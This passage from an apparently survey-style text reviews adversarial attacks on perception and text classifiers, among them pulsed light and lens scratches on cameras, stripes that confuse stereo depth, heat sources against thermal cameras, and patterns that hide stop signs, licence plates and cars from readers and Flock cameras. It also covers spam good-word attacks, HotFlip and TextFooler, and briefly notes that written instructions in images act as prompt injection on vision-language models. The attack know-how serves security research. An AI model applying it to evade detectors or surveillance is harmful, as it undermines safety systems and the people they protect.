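
In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested pulsed light on eight cameras, all but one of which used HDR. They compared it with steady light and with random flashing, to separate the effect of timing from ordinary glare. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames under pulsed light were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and a quarter were that much darker than under random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, the share was about a third in both comparisons. The Wyze camera also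 switched on its night lighting in all 10 trials with pulsed light and in none of the 20 with steady light or random flashing.

Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in only part of the frame. The camera without HDR also noticeably darkened 27% to 30% of frames, though rarely as severely, so merging exposures does not explain the whole effect.

The attack has a short range. The camera tests took place in low light with the source two metres away. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance. Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car outdoors, and the area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23% of frames. The test doesn't show how a moving car would respond.

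The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier. A person viewing the darkened picture might also miss the cone, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

Someone who can reach the camera can tamper with it directly. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang et al., 2026) studies scratches on the lens as an attack. Earlier researchers had put stickers or extra optics on cameras. These changes affect every picture the camera takes, but the attacker has to touch the camera, and the owner may find the damage.

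### Stripes that confuse depth

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing pictures from two lenses. A nearby object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one:

distance = f · B / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and s is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.2 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

The system finds the shift by matching the same detail in both pictures. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a stripe matches its neighbours as well as itself. Shifts of 15, 20 and 25 pixels, corresponding to distances of 13.3, 10 and 8 metres, are then all plausible. If the true shift is 20 and the system picks 25, it places the object two metres too close.

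Researchers in Florida and Japan found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. A fence can cause the same kind of mistake without an attacker. The university gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often the attack would work on the road.

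Repetition alone does not always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), the system estimated that an object 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres, despite a patch with a simple repeated pattern. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more carefully structured pattern. The two results may differ because the researchers used different systems and patterns, and a larger pattern leaves less of the ordinary surface for the system to match.

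Other attacks on stereo vision target learned models more directly. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimizes a camouflage texture for an object's whole surface, so that a depth model blends the object into its background from many viewpoints. This is closer to the 3D-printed turtle, whose texture was also optimized to work from many viewpoints, than to a striped fence.

### Heat against thermal cameras

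Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, so a printed colour pattern at an even temperature has little effect on them. Attackers have instead hidden from surveillance systems by wearing hot and cold patches that exploit the learned model in the person detector. Heat spreads and thermal images are coarse, so these patches cannot use the fine detail of a printed one.

*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, presented in February 2026) uses an external heat source to attack the camera's own processing. The method requires knowledge of the camera but not of the detector. The paper describes three weaknesses.

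- **Contrast.** The camera has to fit a wide range of temperatures into 256 brightness levels. Suppose a scene runs from 10°C to 40°C and the camera spreads the levels evenly. A pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background then differs from it by 85 levels. If a 200°C object enters the scene, the difference shrinks to about 13 levels. Real cameras use more elaborate methods to prevent this, but in some scenes those methods behave almost like an even spread.
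- **Calibration.** The camera regularly corrects for drift in its sensor. If a warm shape stays in view during the correction, the camera can treat it as drift and leave a false shape in later pictures, minutes after the heat source has gone.
- **Reflections.** Heat reflected inside the lens can produce a ghost image that keeps the shape of its source.

The contrast attack lowered the average precision of pedestrian detection, a standard score that reflects both misses and false alarms, by up to 50%. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. These are the highest rates from controlled tests on three cameras, so they may not be typical. Retraining the detector may help it find faint pedestrians, but it cannot recover detail that the camera has discarded.

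### Printed words

Some models can be misled by an ordinary written label. In 2021 OpenAI researchers showed that their CLIP model labelled an apple "iPod" after they stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" to it, which they called a typographic attack. CLIP had learned from pictures and text on the web, where the words in a picture often describe it, so writing was useful evidence of what a picture showed.

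An attacker who uses a misleading written word needs no gradient, surrogate or queries. Letters have strong contrast and simple shapes that people can read from different distances and angles, so they survive the camera without EOT. The same word may also work on several models, because they have all learned to recognize text. It exploits an ability that developers wanted the model to have, unlike an optimized sticker, which usually looks meaningless to people and exploits quirks in how a model processes images.

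This also limits the attack. A classifier trained only on a fixed set of road signs may never have learned to read, so the word "yield" on a stop sign may affect it no more than any other graffiti would. A person can also see at once what the attacker has written.

Vision-language models are more exposed because they use text in pictures to answer questions. A false label can mislead such a model about what an object is, and a written instruction can change what the model does. The instruction is a form of prompt injection, and it can work even if the model reads every word correctly. Developers cannot solve the problem by training the model to ignore text, because a model that describes streets or checks documents has to read it.

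## Tests on commercial road-sign readers and licence-plate cameras

Most of the physical attacks described so far targeted models that the researchers had trained or downloaded. A car's sign reader is a complete product, in which other software determines how the model's output is used. Few research teams have tested such products, because cars are expensive and manufacturers keep the software closed.

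### Thirty attacks on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. The researchers borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to stop them from recognising stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

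The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on transfer attacks. They chose the three published sign-hiding methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were RP2 (the sticker method that Eykholt and colleagues had adapted for detectors), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They computed each pattern on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With five functions to test, this made 30 combinations, and they drove towards each altered sign three times.

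| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The two successful attacks were both against the stop-sign reader of the car that reads both stop signs and speed limit signs. RP2 worked only when the researchers computed it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they computed it on YOLO v5. In both cases the car missed the stop sign in all three runs. The same car read every altered speed limit sign correctly. FTE had fooled a commercial car in a test by the attack's developers, but it failed against all four cars here.

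The average of 6.67% is roughly the chance that a published pattern will work on a function picked at random from this set. It is a poor guide to the one vulnerable function, which was easier to fool than the research models in the original papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may use an older model design, but they could not check either idea. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer and do not name the car.

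The attacks are unlikely to have failed because they were poorly reproduced. The researchers rebuilt all three methods because the original developers had not released their code. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

Three runs per combination is a small sample. A pattern that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16. The 28 unsuccessful combinations are more convincing together, because they failed in all 84 runs. If each run had a 10% chance of success, all 84 would fail only about one time in 7,000.

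The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they tested cars from only four brands but count the sales of five to keep the models anonymous. They also assume that every car of a brand has the same sign reader. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19%.

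### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the cars' resistance came from the software around the model. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, and drove past the sign's former position 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. A car that has stored a stop sign keeps the symbol on its display until it passes that position, while one that has stored a speed limit sign shows the new limit as it passes.

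Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, even after 60 seconds, while the fourth had lost it after 20 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. The researchers call the longer memory spatial memorization, because the car stores the sign's type and position and clears them only after passing that position.

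Continuing to display a sign after detecting it is useful because a lorry may then block the driver's view of a stop sign, and a new speed limit applies only beyond the sign. But it also means that one brief detection is enough to determine what the car displays. If an altered stop sign fools the model for most of the approach but the model recognises it for one second, the car will still display it. Similarly, an attacker who wants the car to display a sign that does not exist needs to fool the model for only one second.

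### Hiding a sign compared with adding one

Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and the attack works at chance i with probability fᵢ. If the chances are independent, then

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

The table gives the results for ten detection moments with the same success rate at each:

| Success at each moment | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
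|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | about 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

At a 90% success rate per frame, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the false sign appears almost every time. At 50%, the hiding attack almost always fails, but the false sign still appears almost every time. Earlier researchers usually reported the average success over all frames, which would be the same for both attacks in every row.

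An attack that works in one video frame will probably work in the next, because the sign, its pattern and the light barely change between them. A camera that takes 20 frames a second records ten in half a second, during which a car at 30 mph moves less than seven metres. If all ten frames succeed or fail together, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames would hide the sign 90% of the time and would also create a false sign 90% of the time. If success in one frame only makes success in the others more likely, the true figure for hiding lies between 35%, the figure for independent frames, and 90%.

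Distance adds another complication, because the success rate changes as the sign grows in the picture. Wang and colleagues measured this outdoors with printed stop signs, in white-box attacks on the research models for which the methods were designed:

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
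| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for the whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 looks moderately effective on average and works almost perfectly beyond 20 metres. But as the car approaches, the model recognises the sign in nine out of ten frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car with spatial memorization would almost certainly display the sign.

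The estimates in the last row are rough because they come from the product formula, which treats the moments as independent, and because they depend on how long the car must see a sign before storing it. The experiments showed only that one second is enough, so the researchers averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, their formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if the car needs a full second and almost zero if it needs 0.05 seconds.

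The same calculation reverses the ranking of two attacks from the SIB paper. In the white-box test, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as the attack that creates false signs. Over the whole approach, the estimated success rates are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for false signs. When the patterns had to transfer to six other research models, the estimates were 12.4% and 64.2%. False signs may therefore be the greater danger to cars with this kind of memory, but this is still a prediction because the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the four cars.

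Storing detected signs in memory does not fully explain why attacks on the cars failed. All six attacks failed on the car that did not retain signs, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. Differences between the surrogate models and the cars' own models probably matter too.

The test conditions also made the signs easier for the cars to read. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach took about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so each car had about six times as long to detect the sign. A pattern that failed on the roof might hide a sign more often on a real road, although motion blur and vibration could also weaken it there.

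### Earlier tests on single cars

An attacker can also make a car misread a sign. The effect of the car's memory then depends on whether a later reading of the sign replaces an earlier one. If it does, a false speed limit has to fool the car just before it passes the sign. Otherwise, the car keeps its first reading. Wang and colleagues leave this question to later work, but two earlier tests on real cars used altered speed limit signs.

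*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the sign reader of one production car. The researchers, who worked at the car electronics supplier Harman, had no access to the reader's model. They trained their own classifiers on German speed limit signs and used an attack averaged over many simulated views, extending the method of Sitawarin and colleagues. They also restricted the changes to shades of grey so they looked more like wear or sun damage.

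The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been costly. Instead, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to design the signs. Roughly 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it read the unaltered sign correctly. They then chose a smaller set by hand, based on its scores and how noticeable the changes were, and printed it.

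Researchers placed altered signs among ordinary ones around a test track in the Negev desert. A car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while they recorded its sign readings from its internal data network. The car misread about 40% of the altered signs, and it misread those on almost every lap.

The 40% success rate describes signs from the best 100 of 1,500 candidates. If 40% of those 100 would have fooled the car and none of the others would have, the rate for all 1,500 would be about 3%. The researchers counted a sign as a success if the car read the intended false limit or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, which they could not explain. They counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, whereas in the test by Wang and colleagues an ignored sign was the attacker's goal.

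This selection makes the two success rates hard to compare, but a real attacker could also select signs this way. An attacker needs only one sign that works, and Morgulis and colleagues screened theirs without the target car. The later study tried one pattern for each combination of sign, method and surrogate, so its low average may underestimate the success rate of an attacker who prepares many patterns and keeps the best.

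In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that a much simpler alteration, a short strip of black tape on one digit of a 35 mph sign, made the camera in two Tesla models from 2016 read the limit as 85. The reading could set the target speed of the car's cruise control, and in a demonstration a car began to speed up before the driver braked. A newer camera from the same supplier, Mobileye, did not make the mistake, and Tesla had by then stopped putting Mobileye's cameras in new cars.

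Mobileye replied that the altered digit could also mislead a person. If so, the sign was closer to an ordinary forgery than to an adversarial example, though this makes little difference to how the car responds. The McAfee test is also good evidence that a wrong reading can affect how a car drives, which a wrong reading on a dashboard display does not show by itself.

### An adversarial rim for a licence plate

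A plate reader gives an attacker two models to fool, since one finds the plate and another reads it.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tried to fool licence-plate readers with a printed border that surrounds the plate without covering any of it. They argue that this makes the border legal in Texas. They tested it on fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, and chose not to test it on commercial cameras because of the possible harm.

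The researchers designed the rim with white-box access to both models, but someone using it needs no access to the camera. They designed it for one vehicle and one plate number and do not claim that it would work with any other plate, car or reader. An attacker might get a commercial model to work from by, for example, stealing a camera's software, and Cox reported such a theft from a Flock camera.

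The researchers trained the rim on 240 photographs of the car and spent less than $100, about half of it on printing. AI coding assistants from 2025 wrote all the software and suggested the study's two main technical ideas, which were to fit the rim to the plate's perspective in each training photograph and to penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty leads to larger shapes that print well. Without it, the plate reader gave almost twice as many correct readings in a digital test.

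The researchers made one rim to disrupt reading in general and another to make the software return a chosen false number that differed from the real one by two characters.

| Conditions | Correct readings with the disruption rim | Chosen false number with the impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
| Rim added to the picture digitally | 72.5% fewer | 15.9% of pictures |
| All photographs of the printed rim | 49.2% fewer | 13.8% |
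| Best light | 60.0% fewer (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |
| Night with camera flash | 35% more | Much weaker |

The percentages in the middle column are relative to the reader's performance without a rim. If it reads 50 of 100 plates correctly without a rim, a 60% reduction means it reads 20 correctly with one. The reader often missed the plate in distant photographs even without a rim, so the absolute effect was smaller than the percentages may suggest.

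The researchers photographed the parked car with a phone from 5 to 50 feet away and with a drone from 1 to 10 metres away. The reader did much worse at long range, with or without a rim. Without a rim, the distance correlation between the reader's errors and the distance to the plate was 0.54, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the strongest relationship).

The phone photographs covered positions up to 20 feet to either side of the plate, and the drone took pictures from heights of up to 3.5 metres. Without a rim, the correlation between errors and viewing angle was about 0.14, barely above the 0.13 that chance could produce. Adding a rim changed the correlation little, so the rims would probably still work against a camera mounted higher or further to the side.

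The disruption rim worked best in full sun. Under a flash at night it backfired, and the share of failed detections fell by 44.3%. A licence plate reflects light straight back to its source, so it looks bright in a flash photograph while the matt paper around it stays dark. The researchers had trained the rim to make the detector draw its box around the whole border. They think that under the flash this helped the detector to find the plate, and the bright characters were then easy to read.

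The result with flash matters because many real plate cameras light the plate themselves, often with infrared. The study did not test infrared and lists it among the problems still to solve. The researchers believe a reflective rim would correct the failure under flash, but they did not make one.

A roadside camera also takes more than one picture of each car. Suppose a rim lowers the chance of a correct reading from 90% to 36% per picture, a 60% reduction. If the pictures were independent, the chance of at least one correct reading would be 74% with three pictures (1 − 0.64³) and 99% with ten. As with road signs, neighbouring pictures are not independent, so the real figures would be lower. The system also has to choose the correct reading from several conflicting ones. Still, the results for single photographs probably overstate how often the rim would defeat such a camera.

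### A patterned car in front of a Flock camera

The best-known recent test involved a commercial camera but is much less well documented. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media presented a small Toyota covered in a printed pattern. They had driven it past a Flock camera, and Swearingen said they had "proved it was effective", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

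In *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*, Rivers (2026) reported that a Flock camera recorded the wrapped Toyota but apparently did not classify it as a car. Rivers noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* described more mixed results in the video. Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. With the body of the car wrapped, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the team also covered the windows, the camera did not trigger. It is unclear whether the August announcement referred to that run or a separate one.

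Several of the most widely repeated claims about the pattern come from Swearingen, who sells clothing with similar designs through his project, noRecognition:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The camera was over 90% confident with no wrap | The filmed test |
| Wrapping only the body was not enough | The filmed test |
| The camera did not trigger with the windows covered | The filmed test |
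| The camera saves no picture below 75% confidence | Swearingen |
| The patterns defeat 11 open-source detection models | Swearingen |
| About 31 million tests support the design | Swearingen |

The tests in the last row were digital, according to Fast Company Middle East (2026), so they used no printed wrap, moving car or camera. Swearingen's system generates a pattern, checks whether detection software still recognises the object under it, and uses the result to improve the next pattern. This resembles a query attack on surrogates followed by a transfer attack on the real camera.

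Success against the 11 models is weak evidence about commercial products. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concludes from that success that the patterns also fool Axon's police body cameras and Clearview AI's face recognition. TechSpot reports only that some of the models are used in systems "associated with" those companies. A product may use a retrained version of a public model, combine it with other models or apply a different confidence threshold. The four-car study found that a pattern's results on research models can be a poor predictor of its effect on a product.

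The filmed test also did not compare the patterned wrap with a plain one. Covering the windows removes a feature that nearly every car has, so a plain vinyl wrap over the body and windows might have lowered the camera's confidence as much as the pattern did. A better test would drive the same car past the camera many times with no wrap, a plain wrap and the patterned wrap, in random order. Carscoops suggests that the camera also relies on details such as the wheels and the car's heat, but a test with one car and an unknown number of passes cannot establish which details matter.

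If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, the pattern only has to lower the confidence from just over 90% to just under 75%. Flock could respond by lowering the threshold, but it would then get more pictures of things that are not vehicles.

Reports of the test also mix two kinds of evasion: the software may fail to recognise the car as a vehicle, or the recording may contain no usable picture of it. According to TechSpot, the pattern does not stop a camera from recording the car. A police officer who knew the time and place could therefore find it by watching the video, although a search for vehicles of that type might miss it.

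If the trigger works as Swearingen describes, the camera would save no photograph of a car it failed to detect. The test reported by Carscoops supports this for one camera and one heavily covered car, but it does not show what the device kept elsewhere in its storage. A nearby security camera that records continuously could still capture the car. The driver would also have to travel with covered side windows in a car that any witness could easily describe.

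## Attacks on text classifiers

A text classifier receives the exact characters that the sender typed, so a spammer doesn't have to account for lenses, lighting or printers. But text is harder to change subtly than an image. An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness by 1/255, whereas there are no intermediate values between two words. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one character, and readers can usually see it.

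Changing one word in a text can also change its correct label. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review and the classifier switches from "positive" to "negative", the new prediction is correct. A small perturbation budget ε more or less guarantees that an image keeps its true label, but there is no such guarantee for text. Researchers therefore limit the number of edits or require the altered text to keep its meaning, though changes in meaning are much harder to measure than changes in pixel brightness.

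### Good words in spam

A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of statistical spam filter in the early 2000s, gives each word a weight based on how often it appears in each type of mail:

weight = ln(share of spam with the word / share of legitimate mail with the word).

A word that appears in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the spam score. A word with the opposite frequencies subtracts 1.39. A spammer can therefore cancel out a suspicious word by adding a "good" one, without changing the advertisement.

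The spammer first has to find the good words. At a conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, presented two ways to attack his own program. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls that the first, adding random words to a short spam message, got only 0.04% of the messages delivered. In the second, each message also contained a link to a remote image, which let the sender see when a message had got through. The sender then trained another filter on the random words in the successful and failed messages. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and an email program that doesn't load remote images stops it.

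Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested attacks that add words to spam so that it passes as legitimate mail. They used two filters, one based on naive Bayes and the other on maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), both trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and an attacker could find them in public collections without sending any test messages.

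An attacker with access to an account behind the filter could do better still. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which produces a message that is only just spam. The attacker then adds one dictionary word at a time to this message, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. This is a hard-label query attack, published 12 years before the Boundary Attack on images.

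The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list from public text | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| First good words found | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

The figures in the first row slightly overstate the attacker's strength, because an attacker would not know which public collection to use. The collection that worked best against naive Bayes worked worst against maximum entropy, where the attack needed 735 words.

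The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before the attack but was easier to fool with test messages. It gave some words very large weights, and its strongest good word alone could provide 63% of the change that a typical spam message needed to get past the filter.

Paul Graham, who had popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers could not guess the best words for getting past a filter because those words, such as the names of friends, differ for each recipient. This is a good argument when each user has a personal filter, but Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users, as a large email provider might, so a single word list worked against everyone.

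Retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks reduced the amount of spam the two filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on messages that included the attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. But the new test apparently used words from the same lists, so it shows that retraining can work against a known list, but a spammer can still look for other words.

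### HotFlip: ranking substitutions by gradient

A neural network has no fixed weight for each word, since a word's effect depends on the words around it. An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect from the input gradient. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do this by treating each position in a text as a list with one entry for every word or character that could stand there. The entry for the one actually present is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing a word changes its entry from 1 to 0 and the new word's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

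slope for the new word − slope for the old word.

Take the review "The plot is slow but the acting is superb", and suppose a classifier gives it a 0.82 probability of being positive. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. The made-up slopes below are for the last word:

| Word | Slope | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| superb (present) | −0.9 | 0 |
| excellent | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| fine | −0.1 | 0.8 |
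| solid | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| awful | 1.8 | 2.7 |

"Awful" would raise the loss most, but it reverses the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues exclude such words by requiring the replacement to have the same part of speech and a similar embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents how a word is used, so words with similar uses have similar lists. The attacker therefore chooses "solid".

The estimated loss is 1.40, which corresponds to a positive probability of about 0.25. If the model's actual output for the new sentence is 0.45, the gradient overestimated the effect, as it often does for images, but the new word still changes the label. If the label had not changed, the attacker would recompute the gradient and change another word. HotFlip keeps several promising versions at each stage because the best first change may not lead to the best pair of changes.

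A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-character substitutions. HotFlip uses the gradient to rank them all after running the model forwards and backwards once, instead of running it separately on each one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a character-level classifier that sorts news into four topics. They changed at most 10% of the characters and accepted only changes that produced non-words. More than 90% of the attacks made the classifier give a wrong topic with at least 0.9 confidence. In one example, changing one letter in "mood" made the classifier move a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. People hardly noticed the changes, and their median accuracy at labeling the stories fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

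Changing the label by replacing whole words was much harder. With the checks on meaning in place, one or two replacements changed the label of only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

### TextFooler: deleting words to find the important ones

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs the target's scores but no gradient. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. For the same review, the results might be:

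| Deleted word | Positive score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.82 | – |
| superb | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| acting | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| plot | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.90 | −0.08 |

If a deletion changes the label, TextFooler also counts the rise in the new label's score. It then skips very common words such as "the" and "but", since replacing them usually breaks the grammar.

TextFooler starts with the most important word, "superb", and collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings. It drops any that are a different part of speech and replaces "superb" with each of the others in turn. A separate model compares each new sentence with the old one, and TextFooler discards the words that change the meaning too much. Suppose three words remain, and the target classifier gives a positive score of 0.79 with "excellent", 0.74 with "terrific" and 0.58 with "grand".

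None of these replacements changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "grand", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "acting". If "playing" gives 0.56 and "performing" gives 0.47, "performing" changes the label and the attack stops. If several words had changed the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest to the original. After 15 queries, the result is "The plot is slow but the performing is grand".

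Jin and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, then one of the best language models for classification, using 1,000 texts from each collection:

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Full film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
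| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack's success depended heavily on which words it changed. Changing the same share of words but picking them at random lowered accuracy on the film-review sentences only to 68.3%.

Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifier label a real article as fake but much harder to make a fake article pass as real. A propagandist would want the latter, so the result is less alarming than it looks. The examples also transferred poorly between models. Other models still correctly labelled 75% to 90% of the full film reviews that had fooled one model, so an attacker would probably need to query the target itself.

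### Do the rewrites keep the meaning?

A native speaker would not write "The performing is grand", and real attack outputs can be much worse. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but many people would also have labeled the altered text negative.

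Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from a genetic attack, which *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* introduced in 2018, averaged 2.70. Both were below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People could also tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

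The researchers then added the grammar checker to TextFooler and raised its similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. The attack on BERT became far less successful:

| Texts | Meaning rating, original and stricter | Success rate, original and stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 3.41 and 4.06 | 85.0% and 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 and 3.94 | 93.2% and 5.3% |
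| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 and 4.18 | 86.6% and 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity contributed far more to the drop in success rate than the grammar check did. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate on film-review sentences only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the similarity limit raised it to 52.9%. HotFlip's earlier 2% success rate under strict rules on words also suggested that such limits make attacks harder.

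Jin and colleagues asked two people to label 100 film-review sentences and their altered versions, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. The pairs scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means "similar" and 0 "dissimilar". *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) also reports that people labelled its examples correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues reply that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

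The two sides partly measured different things. An adversarial example only has to keep its correct label, and a review can stay positive after losing some of its meaning, so agreement on labels is the fairer test. The stricter version of TextFooler probably rejects some valid examples. But Jin and colleagues' test was small, and its examples were made against a model that was weaker than BERT and took fewer changes to fool. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation of several attacks, found that the language was often unnatural and that the altered texts did not properly preserve the original label. The 80% to 90% success rates are clearly too high as a measure of valid adversarial examples, and the true rates probably lie between the two columns.

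How much text quality matters also depends on the attacker. Morris and colleagues accept that visible changes hardly matter in a pirated document, which is much like Gilmer and colleagues' example of an illegal boxing stream. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. A spammer falls in between, because clumsy text may reach the inbox but persuade fewer people.

The results of Morris and colleagues also cover only the replacement of single words. They do not show how BERT would handle paraphrases of whole sentences that keep the meaning, which were difficult to generate automatically in 2020.

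### Misspellings and the Perspective service

An attacker can avoid the problem of synonyms by keeping the words and changing how they are written. Spammers did this long before neural networks. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on Graham-Cumming's MIT talk, notes that most people can read a drug's name with a symbol or spaces in it, but simple word-blocking software might miss it.

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how likely a comment is to be "toxic", meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), published soon after Perspective's launch that year, tested nine insulting phrases from the service's demonstration website. Misspelling or breaking up the insulting words lowered the scores from 79–91% to 2–20% but left the insults readable.

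The results for the nine phrases are selected successes, because the researchers tried different edits until one worked. Random misspellings were less effective. An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could collect successful edits and reuse them without further queries.

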